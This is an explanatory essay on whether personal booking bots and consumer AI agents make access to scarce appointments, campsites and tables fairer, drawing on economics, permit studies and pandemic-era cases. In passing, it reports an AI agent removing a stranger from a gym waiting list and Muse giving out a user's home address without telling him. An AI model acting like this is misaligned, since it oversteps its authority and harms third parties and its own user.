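# Do personal booking bots make access to scarce appointments and reservations fairer?

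## What is a personal booking bot, and how is it said to make access fairer?

A personal booking bot is software that watches a booking website for a scarce slot, such as a medical appointment, visa interview, campsite or restaurant table, and books it for one user's own use. Many of these slots go to whoever books first online, which suits people who can sit at a screen at the right moment but not people who are on shift, caring for someone or too ill to keep refreshing a page.

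Defenders of personal booking bots say the software gives those people a fair chance. Critics usually answer that once everyone has a bot, the slots will go to people with the skill or money to get a better one. Both arguments were already being made in 2013, when an engineer in San Francisco published a bot for restaurant tables. They matter more now that large companies offer AI agents that will try to book a table for anyone who asks.

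### First come, first served

The economists Hagenbach and Kübler (2021) describe in *Allocation of online appointments* how public offices usually assign appointments. The office posts its open slots online, and each person who needs one logs on and picks from those still available. The office charges nothing because it wants everyone to have equal access, and the procedure looks egalitarian as long as everyone can get online and navigate the site.

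In matching theory, the branch of economics that studies how to assign things like school places, first-come-first-served booking is a serial dictatorship. People stand in some order, the first person takes the slot they like best, the next picks from the remainder, and so on until the slots run out. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, point out that a batch lottery, which collects requests over a set period and then draws the winners at random, has the same structure. The difference is that the lottery orders people by chance rather than by speed. Most of the argument about personal booking bots is about what makes some people faster, and whether that is a good reason to put them ahead of others.

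When more people want slots than there are slots available, the same number go without no matter how the order is decided. A bot adds no slots, so when it gets one for its user, someone else (the displaced person) loses a slot they would otherwise have had.

Slots open in two ways. A release is the announced moment when a batch of new slots opens for booking, and a person has to be free at that moment to get one. Ontario Parks lets campers book up to five months ahead, and Ottawa Now's *The silent war to book a campsite* (2026) gives the example of a camper who has to log in at 7 a.m. on a Tuesday in February to get a site for July 17. A cancellation slot reappears at an unpredictable time because someone gave it up, so a person trying to get one by hand has to keep looking, possibly for weeks.

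Software gives the clearest advantage when slots appear at unpredictable times. Hagenbach and Kübler advise offices against putting slots online at random and changing times, because only people with software would know when to look. They are concerned about resellers, but cancellations also open slots at unpredictable times, and a carer's bot then has the same advantage as a reseller's over a person who checks the page at lunch.

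### Alerts, bots, agents and resellers

An alert service tells users when a slot is open but leaves the booking to them. During the London Olympics, the entrepreneur Adam Naisbitt ran one on Twitter that posted whenever his software found newly available seats. The New Statesman reported that it drew more than 100,000 followers and helped thousands of people get tickets. Users of an alert service don't have to keep checking for openings, but they still have to be free when the message arrives, so it is little help to a nurse in the middle of a ward round.

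A single-purpose bot also makes the booking, on one site or for one kind of good. Cartdash, which appeared in April 2020, found and took delivery slots on the grocery service Instacart. A general AI agent isn't built for a particular site. The user types something like "get me a table on Friday" and the agent works out where to look and what to click. It may act in ways the user didn't expect. In August 2026, an agent whose owner wanted a place in a gym class reportedly removed another customer from the waiting list, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

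Reseller bots book slots to resell them. MS NOW's *Not just Taylor Swift tickets* found them booking restaurant tables, driver's licence appointments and public campsites, with tables reselling for $50 to $1,000. In New York City, the no-show rate for restaurant bookings rose from around 5% to as much as 30% because some of the tables went unsold. A personal booking bot, by contrast, is supposed to book a table only for someone who plans to use it.

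Personal booking bots and resellers can be hard to tell apart. California passed a law in 2019 against reselling driver's licence appointments, but Hagenbach and Kübler report that resellers carried on, saying they merely offered a service to future drivers. A company that books one appointment for a customer who has already asked for it somewhat resembles a personal booking bot for hire, unlike a company that takes slots first and then looks for customers. The argument about fairness to people who cannot watch a screen concerns booking for one's own use, and resellers matter to it mainly because they compete for the same slots.

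### Diogo Mónica's bot

In 2013 Diogo Mónica, a security engineer at the payments company Square, could not get a table at State Bird Provisions, a San Francisco restaurant that took bookings up to 60 days ahead through the website Urbanspoon. He first built an alert service, a script that checked the booking page once a minute and emailed him when it changed. From the emails, he learned that new tables were released at four in the morning and were all booked within the hour. He used this knowledge and the occasional cancellation to start getting tables again.

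Then the alerts stopped helping. He checked the data again and found that the good times were booked within a minute of release, and cancellation slots disappeared in the time it took the page to load. He concluded that he was competing with software that could book tables as well as watch for them, so he wrote his own. The New Statesman reported that on some days it made two or three bookings in his name, and that he thought he had eaten at the restaurant about 15 times. So even a bot that serves only its owner can take more than a fair share.

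He also published the code. Consumerist's *Sick Of Losing Dinner Reservations To Bots, Engineer Creates A Better Bot* repeats the reason he gave to the technology site Ars Technica: "It seems unfair that only technical people get to dine" at the fashionable restaurants. He planned a website that would let people who could not program use the bot. Until then, Quartz's *Bots are battling for restaurant reservations in San Francisco* observed, only people who knew how to run a Ruby script had an equal chance at a table.

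In a statement added to BuzzFeed News' *Why Robots Are Stealing Your Dinner Reservations*, Urbanspoon said its data on the restaurant did not support Mónica's findings, but it declined to disclose any. Mónica replied that people should check for themselves. He had inferred that bots were involved from how fast tables were booked, and his inference got some support when many programmers who had read his post wrote to him to admit they had built similar tools. Bots were very probably taking some of the tables, but nobody outside Urbanspoon could say how many.

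Fortune (2014) describes an earlier case, a programmer named Hung who started with Momofuku Ko, a 12-seat New York restaurant that opened in 2008 and released its tables at 10 a.m., six days ahead. Hung later booked State Bird Provisions so often that for a time the restaurant cancelled every reservation he made.

Mónica gave away his bot to make access fairer, but he foresaw the objection that people with the best algorithms would have an edge over everyone else. "Think of this war like high-frequency trading," he said in the BBC's *Coding skills help geeks get top tables*, referring to stock trading in which programs compete over tiny fractions of a second. He was already thinking about how to get ahead again, and said his next step might be to move his server closer to the booking site's. He joked on Twitter that he would need the extra microsecond now that everyone had his code. Hakimov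 and colleagues note that the importance of speed in financial markets has led to enormous investments in fast data connections.

### From scripts to consumer agents

Thirteen years later, the Ruby script is no longer necessary. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on September 8, 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), people need no technical experience to use it, and it can open a browser, fill out forms, and keep working after they close the app. It connects to the restaurant-booking service OpenTable and to Ticketmaster, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. By December, Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) described dinner reservations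 as one of the standard chores for which companies market these agents.

This is close to the website that Mónica wanted to build, but on a far larger scale. Some booking platforms oppose it; Resy, for one, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A few hundred engineers with scripts could make one restaurant hard to book, but a product aimed at billions of people could put an agent on every phone and alter who gets campsites and clinic appointments.

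### The equalization defense

The case for personal booking bots as a force for fairness has four premises.

1. When people book by hand, first-come-first-served booking rewards free time. The slot goes to someone who can be at a screen at the release, or who can keep checking for cancellation slots.
2. People have very unequal amounts of that kind of free time, for reasons that are arbitrary as far as the slot is concerned. A bus driver's shift says nothing about how badly she needs the appointment.
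3. A bot watches in its user's place, so it removes the advantage of having free time.
4. The people whom bots help are the people whom the manual contest shuts out.

It follows that personal booking bots make access fairer.

The claim that a bot removes the advantage of free time is most convincing for cancellation slots, where people booking by hand lose mainly because they aren't watching when a slot opens. When new slots are released, many people are there trying to book and still lose because the bot is faster. In that case, the bot makes up for its user's absence but also gives the user an advantage over people who were there.

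Mónica's own story least supports the claim about who gets helped. Asked who else was running a bot, he told BuzzFeed News, "Every single engineer in SF that is also a foodie." Lack of time had not shut these people out of the old system. His complaint was about technical skill, and publishing the code was a sensible answer to it. The equalization defense is about time, so it holds only if bots reach the bus driver in particular, and letting anyone use one doesn't ensure that.

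The security writer Schneier, in *Automatic Instacart Bots*, quotes the maker of Cartdash, one such bot, as saying that people who can use Instacart can use Cartdash. Asked about shoppers who would never hear of it and would lose out to those who had, the maker said it was "a matter of awareness, not technical ability." That answers the charge that bots favor programmers, but it doesn't help a shopper who has never heard of Cartdash and can't find a delivery slot.

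### The contest reply

The reply starts from the tools.

1. Bots differ in quality. One checks the page more often than another, completes the form sooner or copes with more websites.
2. Quality follows skill and money. The better bots go to people who can write and adjust their own, or who can pay.
3. Once most of the people who want a slot have a bot, merely having one is no advantage, and the slots go to the people with the better bots.

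Wide adoption therefore changes who wins without making the contest fair.

As early as 2013, the New Statesman found ready-made ticket bots on sale for £385 to £645, depending on the site they attacked. Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* that the vast majority of users should be able to do what they need on the free tier. If that holds for booking, and a paying user's agent is no more likely to get the table, the premise about money is much weaker.

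The reply also doesn't rule out that bots make access fairer than before, which is all the defense claims. A contest between bots might favor skilled and well-off people but shut out fewer people, or less needy ones, than the contest of free time did. To refute the defense outright, a critic has to show that good bots are at least as unevenly distributed as free time, or that they go to the same people who have free time.

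Keiwan Wind, an assistant professor of information systems at McMaster University in Canada, comes close to claiming this. Isaacs (2026) interviewed Wind for *The AI in the line* after The Globe and Mail had found it remarkably easy to get a high-demand booking with an AI bot. Wind granted that first-come-first-served systems "were never completely equitable." They already favor people with flexible schedules, digital literacy, fast internet and the ability to be at a screen at exactly the right moment. Wind said AI can amplify those inequalities enormously, and that asking everyone to get a better agent just creates an arms race.

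Wind adds a drawback that is missing from the numbered argument. As some people gain an edge from agents, others feel they have to use one to keep up, until having an agent is almost required to take part. People who don't want to give an AI company their logins then lose a chance they used to have. Agents can also find cheap local campgrounds and classes for people anywhere in the world, so wealthier outsiders would compete with the residents the prices were set for.

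Wind thinks an agent that helps one person get through a website may be legitimate. Wind would judge a bot by whom it acts for and how much one person or company is acquiring. Wind would rather see booking systems redesigned than leave each customer to find a better agent.

The prediction that AI will amplify the old inequalities needs more support than Wind gives it. A bot makes a flexible schedule and a free moment at the right time less important, but makes digital literacy and fast internet more important. The total effect depends on how much the people with the time to book also have the better technology. Bots widen the gap if the office worker with the open browser tab also has the best agent, but narrow it if the bus driver can get one just as good. Wind cites no figures on this, and says that there is not yet good evidence of how widely people use AI agents to book campsites or swimming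 lessons.

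## Who is shut out when slots go to whoever is watching?

The equalization defense starts from the claim that booking without bots already favors people with the right kind of free time. Long before booking moved online, economists studied who benefits when people have to wait for a free but scarce good, and several argued that the poor do.

### The price of a free slot

The standard account of how waiting works as a price comes from Barzel's *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (1974). Suppose an office gives away a fixed number of permits at noon, one per person, and more people want them than can have them. People come early to get one, and others come earlier still, until the time the last successful person spends waiting is worth as much to them as the permit. Clemson University's *Queuing Lines and Lists*, a set of lecture notes on the model, gives the wait as t* = P*/w, where w is the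 hourly wage and P* is the money price at which demand would match supply. If the permits would have sold for $60 and everyone earns $20 an hour, the line forms three hours before noon. The office charges nothing, but each person in line gives up $60 worth of time that nobody else receives.

The same wait costs more for people with higher wages. Sah (1987), in *Queues, Rations, and Market*, writes the full price of a queued good as its money price plus the waiting time multiplied by the person's wage. Three hours in line costs $45 for someone who earns $15 an hour and $180 for someone who earns $60. Nichols, Smolensky and Tideman argued in 1971 that queues make goods cheaper for the poor, and Ooghe (2019), in *Markets, Queues, and Taxes*, quotes their reason: "time is more equally distributed than money." Sah found that people with low enough wages do better under a queue than under a market,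 and better still under a ration, which lets everyone buy up to a fixed amount without waiting. Nobody can divide a clinic appointment into rations, so the nearest equivalent would be an equal chance in a draw.

Barzel was less sure that the poor would end up with more of the good. The longest people will wait is the most they would pay in money divided by what an hour is worth to them. An hour is worth more to high earners, but they may also be willing to pay a lot more for the good. If one person earns twice as much as another and would pay three times as much for a campsite, they will wait one and a half times as long for it.

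In the Clemson notes, high earners fill the queue when demand responds more to income than to price. Let demand be q = αP^β I^γ, where P is the price, I is income, β is the price elasticity (the percentage change in demand when the price rises by 1%, a negative number) and γ is the income elasticity. If each person gets one unit, the most they will pay is proportional to I^(γ/|β|). Dividing that by the wage, which rises in step with income, gives the longest wait they will accept, which is proportional to I^(γ/|β| − 1). This wait grows with income when γ is larger than |β|.

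Camping trips and fashionable restaurants may well meet that condition. Medical appointments probably meet it less often, since illness doesn't increase with income. *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms* estimated consumer demand in a market where waiting times limited shortages. People responded to longer waits about as strongly as they would be expected to respond to higher prices, and rationing by willingness to wait did not necessarily direct the goods to the poor.

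### When an hour doesn't cost an hour's wage

This whole debate prices an hour at the person's wage. On a booking website, that is often wrong.

A warehouse worker might lose $20 of pay each time she tries for an appointment, because she has to start her shift late. If she has a 1 in 10 chance each time, she needs ten attempts on average, so the free appointment costs her an average of $200. About 35% of people in her position would still have nothing after ten attempts, and about one in ten would have nothing after 22 attempts and $440 in lost pay. A desk worker who opens the same page between two emails has the same odds and loses no pay. She may earn twice as much per hour, which by Sah's formula should mean she faces the higher price, but her employer pays for those minutes.

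The expected cost is the loss per attempt divided by the chance of success. If the site gets busier and the chance falls to 1 in 50, the warehouse worker's appointment costs $1,000 on average, while the desk worker's still costs almost nothing. If the appointment isn't worth that much to the warehouse worker, she has no reason to log on, and no record of failed attempts will include her.

The view that queues favor the poor holds best for low earners who have hours to spare, such as a retired person on a small pension or someone between jobs. They can do well when everyone books by hand, and some of them would lose slots to other people's bots. The view fails for low earners whose hours are taken up by a job, a small child or a parent who can't be left alone. Other queues also take up their time. A law scholar points out in The Conversation that poorer Americans face more lines they can't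 avoid, for housing, health care and immigration services, while wealthier people can often pay to skip theirs.

Releasing slots online at a set time weakens the case for queues further. Someone with time to spare can join a physical line at 5 a.m. and be first, but logging on three hours before an 8 a.m. release gains very little. The contest becomes a race, in which being free all morning helps little more than being free for the ten minutes around the release. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* adapts Barzel's model to races and tests it on more than 73,000 homestead claims from five land rushes and a lottery. Settlers raced faster when the land was better or racing was cheaper.

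Getting a cancellation slot is more like standing in line, because each extra hour of watching improves a person's chances. The Conversation reports that during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, Los Angeles clinics gave doses that were about to expire to "vaccine chasers" who had waited for them. A retired person could wait more easily than someone on a late shift.

### The same river trips, by lottery and by race

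People who fail to get a slot usually leave no trace in the booking records, so it is hard to find out who they are. One way around this is to find identical slots that some people got by racing to book and others got by chance. Hughes (2026), in *Online Reservation Systems, Buying Frenzies and Equitable Access to Public Lands*, found such slots on nine rivers in the American West.

Rafters who want to run these rivers without a commercial guide enter a permit lottery in December or January on Recreation.gov, the US government's booking site for campsites and permits. Permits the winners don't claim go on sale some weeks later, at 8 a.m. Mountain Time on an announced date, to whoever books first. Nobody can resell a permit, because managers check the holder's identity before the trip.

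The people who won permits in the race lived in zip codes where the median household income was $3,027, or about 4%, higher than in the zip codes of the lottery winners. When Hughes compared only trips on the same river with the same start date, the gap was $2,856. The gap was also $1,400 wider for each additional 10,000 page views on the day of the sale. At Dinosaur National Monument in 2020, about 2,200 users loaded the page more than 76,000 times on a day when the site awarded 24 permits.

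Hughes also estimated what would happen if every permit were first come, first served. Users from the richest quarter of zip codes would get 25% more value from the trips than users from the poorest quarter. But the richest and poorest quarters did about equally well on the Salt River, and the poorest quarter did substantially better on the Middle Fork of the Salmon.

A 4% difference in neighborhood income is fairly small. It may hide bigger differences between individuals, since a night-shift nurse and an accountant on the same street count as identical in these data. But we can't tell from it how many people the race for slots shut out.

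It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from differences in free time. If working hours keep poorer people away, the gap should shrink when the sale falls on a weekend. It shrank by about $1,000, but that could easily be chance. Among people for whom the sale began at 9 a.m. local time, the estimated gap was about $10,000, but the standard error was more than $15,000, so the estimate is almost no evidence either way. Hughes concludes that scheduling may play a role, and adds that if poorer people stay away because taking part is too much of a burden, the race has still reduced their access.

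The equalization defense needs evidence about booking by hand, but people with software could compete for these bookings too. Hughes mentions bots and multiple devices as ways people may respond to a crowded sale, and the booking records don't show who used them. If software was more common in richer zip codes in 2019 and 2020, part of the gap supports the contest reply instead.

### Seven parks and five campgrounds

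Hughes (2025), in *Reservation Policies and Equity in National Park Access*, studied about 5.3 million reservations for entry to seven national parks, or to popular places inside them, between 2021 and 2024. He measured how competitive each release was by the share of permits booked in the first five minutes. For sunrise on Cadillac Mountain in Acadia National Park, more than 90% of the permits released shortly before the visit were booked within five minutes.

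Successful users in the most competitive short-notice releases came from zip codes with incomes about $2,700 to $5,000 higher than the zip codes of people who booked on the day of their visit. Hughes controlled for weekends, holidays and the season because popular dates might attract richer visitors. Glacier National Park also provided something close to an experiment when it opened all of its main mountain road one July and released more permits. The share of permits taken in the first five minutes fell from about 90% to about 70%, and the average income in permit holders' zip codes fell from about $85,000 to between $75,000 and $80,000.

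Rocky Mountain National Park raised one of its daily reservation allotments from 600 to 1,200 in July 2021, after finding that about a third of people with reservations didn't turn up. Competition eased, and the average income of the zip codes where bookers lived fell by about $2,000. The park releases its day-ahead permits in the early evening, when many office workers have left their desks, so being able to keep a browser open at work probably doesn't fully explain the advantage of richer areas. But parents are also making dinner then, and late shifts are under way.

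Hughes found a separate effect of having to book far in advance. Yosemite changed its booking calendar between 2021 and 2024, which changed how far ahead of a visit the advance permits ran out. Each extra day was associated with $21 to $24 more in zip-code income. An increase from 30 days to 180 would correspond to $3,150 to $3,600 more, about as much as the effect of intense competition for permits.

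Campsites show a similar pattern. In *Exclusionary effects of campsite allocation through reservations in U.S. national parks*, Rice, Rushing and colleagues (2022) studied five campgrounds where some driving loops required an online reservation and others were first come, first served. They bought location data for about 3,250 phones that were there overnight in the 2019 high season. They used each phone's usual evening location to identify the camper's home neighborhood, then looked up its median income in census figures. As a check, they compared these home areas with the zip codes in the official booking records, and the two matched closely.

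At all five campgrounds, campers in the reservable loops came from richer neighborhoods than campers in the non-reservable loops. The income gap was statistically significant at three of the campgrounds, where it ranged from $5,084 to $6,369. At Oak Ridge, near Washington, D.C., campers in the reservable loops also came from neighborhoods with a significantly larger share of white residents. Price and amenities don't explain the income gap, because they didn't depend on whether a site was reservable.

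The study compares two kinds of first come, first served, because people who drove up without a reservation also had to get there before others. So it provides little evidence about how unfair online booking is compared with an equal chance for everyone. It does suggest that turning up in person, which is closer to the queue that Nichols and colleagues had in mind, lets in more people from poorer areas than booking online months ahead. Rice and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the online race from the effect of having to plan ahead, though Hughes later tried to.

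These studies support the claim that online first-come-first-served booking favors richer areas, even when nobody can resell the slots. It could plausibly do so by rewarding free time, as the warehouse worker's arithmetic shows, but the direct evidence for this is weak. The studies are also about holidays. People who need a clinic appointment may be too ill to compete for one, and a 4% gap among rafters is a poor guide to how many patients miss out.

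The evidence is thinnest for cancellation slots, where the equalization defense is most convincing. Hughes excluded permits booked after the first day from the river study. He noted that these were mainly cancellations and that they probably went to a different type of user, such as people with unusually flexible schedules or subscribers to monitoring services. That fits the defense's account of who gets slots that appear at random, but it is an educated guess in an endnote.

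### Which barriers could a bot remove?

The river lottery and the river race ran on the same website, so both groups excluded anyone who had no internet connection or couldn't read the pages. The 4% therefore doesn't include the effect of those barriers. People lose slots for several reasons, and a bot deals with some of them much better than others.

Personal booking bots are most helpful to people who can't be free when slots are released. A user can set one up the night before and be asleep, driving a bus or in surgery when booking opens at 8 a.m. This works unless the site sends a confirmation code that the user has to enter immediately.

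A bot can take over repeated checking just as easily. For the warehouse worker, it cuts the cost of an attempt from $20 to almost nothing. The expected cost of the appointment is then close to zero even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, so she can afford to keep trying for weeks.

A less obvious barrier is not knowing how a booking site works. Government Technology reports that Recreation.gov can be daunting for people who have nobody to teach them how to use it, and dates open at an exact time that depends on the user's time zone. Rice and colleagues cite the site's own example of nearly 19,000 people trying for the same 57 campsites. A newcomer who is still looking for the right button has little chance in that situation. A bot built for the site has the release time and the sequence of clicks in its code, so its user only has to know that the bot exists.

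Slow or inaccessible pages also shut people out. Someone who uses a screen reader, or whose hands shake, may take several minutes to fill in a form that others finish in twenty seconds. A bot fills in the form at the same speed for everybody. But the bot's app has to work with the screen reader, and a visual puzzle meant to keep bots out may stop both the bot and its user.

Whether a bot helps people with limited English depends on the kind of bot. A general AI agent can take a request in Vietnamese and complete an English form, but a script with English settings still requires the user to read English. Either way, the appointment itself may be in English.

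A missing device or connection is much harder to get around. Rice and colleagues cite a 2021 Pew Research Center finding that Black and Hispanic adults in the United States are less likely than white adults to have a traditional computer or high-speed internet at home. A bot that runs on a company's servers helps someone with a slow connection, because they need to send only one message. A person with no smartphone, email address or bank card still needs someone else to make the booking, as volunteers did for many people during the vaccine rollout.

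A bot also can't give people control over their schedules. In a 1973 survey that Rice and colleagues cite, only 34% of California campers had jobs that allowed them to plan a trip twelve weeks ahead. In February, a nurse's bot can book her a campsite for mid-July, but if her hospital publishes its rota a month in advance, she won't know until June whether she can use it.

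## How does a bot help one person who cannot watch, and has it?

Suppose a care worker on late shifts needs to see a dermatologist, and the clinic's next free appointment is four months away. Earlier ones open up only when other patients cancel. She tells a bot which clinics she can reach, which mornings she has off and how much notice she needs. The bot loads the booking page at regular intervals and compares any opening with those limits. When one fits, the bot either alerts her or books the appointment, and she then confirms it or gives it up.

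Cartdash, the grocery bot, worked much this way. According to the description Schneier quotes, users filled their Instacart basket as normal, then gave Cartdash their login, phone number and tip, and chose whether to take the first delivery slot or be more flexible. Cartdash logged in, reloaded the checkout page until a slot appeared and placed the order without further input from the user.

Some bots check far more often than others. Chris Streeter, a software engineer, wanted a campsite in a California redwood park for Easter weekend. KQED reported that his bot checked for cancellations every 15 minutes and notified him on his Mac. TableSweep, a free website for restaurant tables, scanned OpenTable every five seconds. *Can't secure a reservation to a hot restaurant?* (McCue, 2014) describes a test in which OpenTable showed nothing for Saturday night at a fashionable 40-seat sushi restaurant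 in New York, and TableSweep found a table for 5:45 p.m. in about five seconds.

### Where the process breaks down

Many booking sites check who is booking, and the user may be busy when the check needs their attention. CoWIN, the Indian government's website for COVID-19 vaccine appointments, required a one-time password before users could search, and NDTV reported that slots were often gone by the time they had entered it. Anyone booking at Berlin's citizens' offices has ten minutes to enter a code from an email, according to All About Berlin's *How to get a Bürgeramt appointment in Berlin*. The care worker can't do that while she is lifting a patient. She could let an agent read her email, but that gives it a lot of access for the sake of one appointment.

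Booking a campsite or ticket usually requires a card as well. Muse, Meta's agent, uses the payment company Stripe so that the AI doesn't receive the card number, according to the travel magazine Afar. Many people would still want to approve a purchase before the agent made it. Afar cites a survey in which only 2% of leisure travelers were willing to let an autonomous agent book a ticket.

A booking bot that must ask the user for approval works like an alert service, because someone else may take the slot before she sees the message. If she knows exactly what she would accept, she can avoid the delay by approving it in advance, for example any weekday morning before June at either of two clinics.

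Setting up an agent also takes time, which its user is short of. The BBC journalist Tristan Redman let one organize his life for a month. Antena 3's *Un jurnalist BBC s-a lăsat pe mâna inteligenței artificiale* reported that installing it and connecting it to his apps was harder than he expected, and that the agent kept asking for permission to use personal information. In the first week it did little more than send him his schedule. Later it helped him find ballet tickets for his daughter.

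A bot's mistakes can harm other people as well as its user. The programmer behind TableSweep had an earlier bot that once accidentally booked every seat in a 12-seat restaurant. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot* reports that the agent that removed a stranger from a gym waiting list could not put the person back when told to. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a man in Toronto who had Muse sell a keyboard for him. Muse agreed a sale and gave out his home address without telling him, and the buyer turned up outside his house late at night. A bot that only books appointments at a named clinic can make fewer kinds of mistake, but it may still book the wrong day.

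### Five minutes or two seconds

How much a bot helps depends mostly on how long slots stay open. Suppose each cancellation slot stays open for five minutes and may appear at any time of day or night. Someone who checks the page three times a day can catch slots that appear during 15 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the chance of catching any one slot is about 1%. If 20 slots appear over a few weeks, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 15/1440)^20, or about 19%. A bot that checks every minute detects all 20.

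Suppose many other people have bots that book, and each slot lasts only 2 seconds. Three checks a day then cover 6 of the day's 86,400 seconds, so the chance of catching any given slot falls to about 0.007%.

| Time between checks | Sees a given 5-minute slot | Sees at least one of 20 | Sees a given 2-second slot | Sees at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three checks a day | 1% | 19% | 0.007% | 0.14% |
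| 15 minutes | 33% | over 99.9% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 1 minute | 100% | 100% | 3% | 49% |

When slots stay open for five minutes, even a script as slow as Streeter's is almost certain to see at least one of the 20. Any bot would do for the care worker, and an alert may be enough if she can answer it quickly. When slots last two seconds, a bot that checks every minute has about an even chance of seeing one, and an alert is useless because nobody can fill in a form that fast.

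So her gain depends on other people not having bots. The same software might get her an appointment this month and fail next year, even if her shifts stay the same. Two seconds is a plausible figure. Adventure Journal's *How Technology Decides Whether You Get the Campsite You Want* describes bots selling out entire campgrounds on one booking site in less than a second.

Real slots don't appear evenly around the clock, and someone who knows when to look can do much better than 1%. Nicolas Bouliane, who runs a website for immigrants in Berlin, tested the local advice that the citizens' offices release new appointments at 7 a.m. His script looked every two minutes for a month. He reports in *10:10 is the best time to look for a Bürgeramt appointment* that the advice was wrong, because new appointments appeared throughout the working day. A single look at a random time had a 13% chance of finding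 one, compared with 90% at exactly 10:10 on a weekday.

A newcomer who could check at 10:10 and wait several weeks for the appointment hardly needed a bot. Someone who was on a building site then, or who needed papers urgently, had worse odds. The tip would presumably become less useful as more people followed it.

### Groceries in April 2020

During the first pandemic lockdowns, some Americans went weeks without finding a grocery delivery slot. For people at high risk from the virus, a slot could spare them a trip to a crowded shop. Programmers built bots for Amazon Fresh and Whole Foods. Business Insider's *Developers are creating grocery bots to nab Whole Foods delivery slots* (2020) reported that these alerted users when a slot was available, and that some also sped up the whole checkout. Vice reported that one maker, the data scientist Pooja Ahuja, released hers to the public.

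The Counter's *Bots are creating a digital divide for Amazon food delivery* warned that elderly people and others at high risk who used little technology were less able to access the bots. These people could lose delivery altogether as other shoppers adopted bots. The case may therefore not support the equalization defense, even though the need was real and the tools were public.

Commenters had the same disagreement when Schneier wrote about Cartdash. He acknowledged that it gave users an unfair advantage in finding a slot, but thought it was not really different from the "sniping" programs that place last-moment bids on eBay. One reader described stores that released delivery slots very early in the morning and had usually run out by 9 a.m., which was unfair to anyone on a factory shift. Another replied that nearly everyone on eBay now assumes the other bidders have sniping software, so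 the advantage goes to whoever has the fastest connection.

Several readers blamed Instacart. They argued that nobody would have needed Cartdash if Instacart had let shoppers put in a request and wait their turn. This evidence does not show whether Cartdash's users were people on factory shifts or people who read technology news. Cartdash had closed by the end of the month, when Instacart was taking legal action against bots that placed orders automatically.

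### Vaccine appointments in 2021

Finding a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021 was hard even for people with time to spare. One Ohio county had 102 vaccination sites, each with its own booking link, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Today's Arms Race*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Vaccine Signups Cater to the Tech-Savvy, Leaving Out Many* (2021) describes Mary Christian, 71, who spent hours on her phone, her iPad and Mississippi's registration line. Software could do most of this work.

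In New York, Huge Ma built TurboVax, a bot that scanned city and state vaccine sites and tweeted any openings. Building it cost $50 and took less than two weeks, according to Fox 5 New York's *'Vax Daddy' praised for helping New Yorkers find vaccine appointments*. For a separate site, NYC Vaccine List, 20 volunteers compiled openings from more than 50 locations. The Optimist Daily (2021) put the site's traffic at about 16,000 visitors a day.

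The clearest example is from New Jersey, where Benjamin Shover got his father a vaccine appointment through an alert from the Twitter bot @nj_vaccine, a month after signing up for the state's registry. His father was 70, physically disabled and not comfortable with technology, and arthritis made it hard for him to search for an appointment online. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Meet the Vaccine Appointment Bots* adds that Kenneth Hsu, the software engineer who built the bot, had first wanted to help his own parents-in-law.

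The most prominent vaccine bots sent alerts but did not book appointments, so someone still had to respond while the slot was open. Shover could do that for his father. Sebastian D'Elia, a spokesperson for Union County, New Jersey, objected that other people had nobody to do it for them and that only some residents would ever see a post on Twitter.

The county added a test to its booking page that stopped one of the bots. The bot's maker, Noah Marcus, replied that the system already favored "the person who can just sit in front of their computer all day." He was right about who got appointments when people booked by hand, but the county also had a point, because alerts on Twitter mostly helped people who used Twitter and were free when an alert arrived.

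Boston University's *Can't Get a COVID-19 Shot?* reports that the mathematician Jonathan Huggins built a vaccine site because he saw appointments going to tech-savvy people with time to keep refreshing the page. Those who missed out included people over 75 without internet, people who worked long hours, carers and people who didn't speak English. Cahoon, a Massachusetts bot maker, told Sung that relying on Twitter created its own inequities, and hoped the bot would reduce at least some of them.

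In rural Franklin County, Massachusetts, a bot's alert made access worse for the people a vaccine clinic was meant to serve. After the bot publicized the clinic's appointments, 95% went to people from outside the county, many from the Boston area two hours away. Officials cancelled the whole day, moved to a private booking system and told residents about it through senior centers and town officials. The county had reserved these doses for residents who were slower to hear about them, though the outsiders may have needed vaccines just as much.

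Volunteers did more than software to get help to particular people. In Chicago, a group of 45 booked over 750 appointments for older people and others, and refused to send people from a northern suburb to clinics on the southwest side. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, also reported that two volunteers in California booked an estimated 350 appointments. In New York, people with little internet access could call volunteers who searched for an appointment and registered them. These volunteers could tell whom they were helping, while TurboVax sent the same tweet to everybody.

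In India, where people aged 18 to 44 could at first register for vaccination only online, some bots booked slots automatically. The News Minute distinguished these from tools that sent alerts. The Wire Science found 438 public scripts for CoWIN, the country's vaccination portal, on the code-sharing site GitHub, though many only sent alerts. A 2021 report quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *ADM Systems and the COVID-19 pandemic in India* described tech-savvy people in Kerala sharing apps that booked a slot as soon as one opened.

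RS Sharma, who chaired the panel that managed CoWIN, denied any unfair use of the platform. Nobody has shown how many slots the scripts took. Still, people who could find and run a script had a clear advantage over people who only had an alert. The Next Web spoke to several people who had received an alert and logged on quickly but found the slots already gone.

Many others could use neither. Just over half of Indians owned a smartphone, according to Fortune (2021), and only 38% of women did. For every 1,000 men who had received a first dose, 846 women had. Unequal access to phones may partly explain this gap, but so could many other factors.

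### Berlin's appointment finder

Bouliane's free appointment finder is perhaps the best example in favor of booking bots outside the pandemic. People who move to Berlin have to register their address, and until they do, they may be unable to get a tax ID or use other services. When Bouliane built the tool in 2022, the only available appointments were often four to eight weeks away, and sooner ones appeared mainly during working hours. He explains in *Bürgeramt appointment finder* that he had faced the same problem as an immigrant in 2015.

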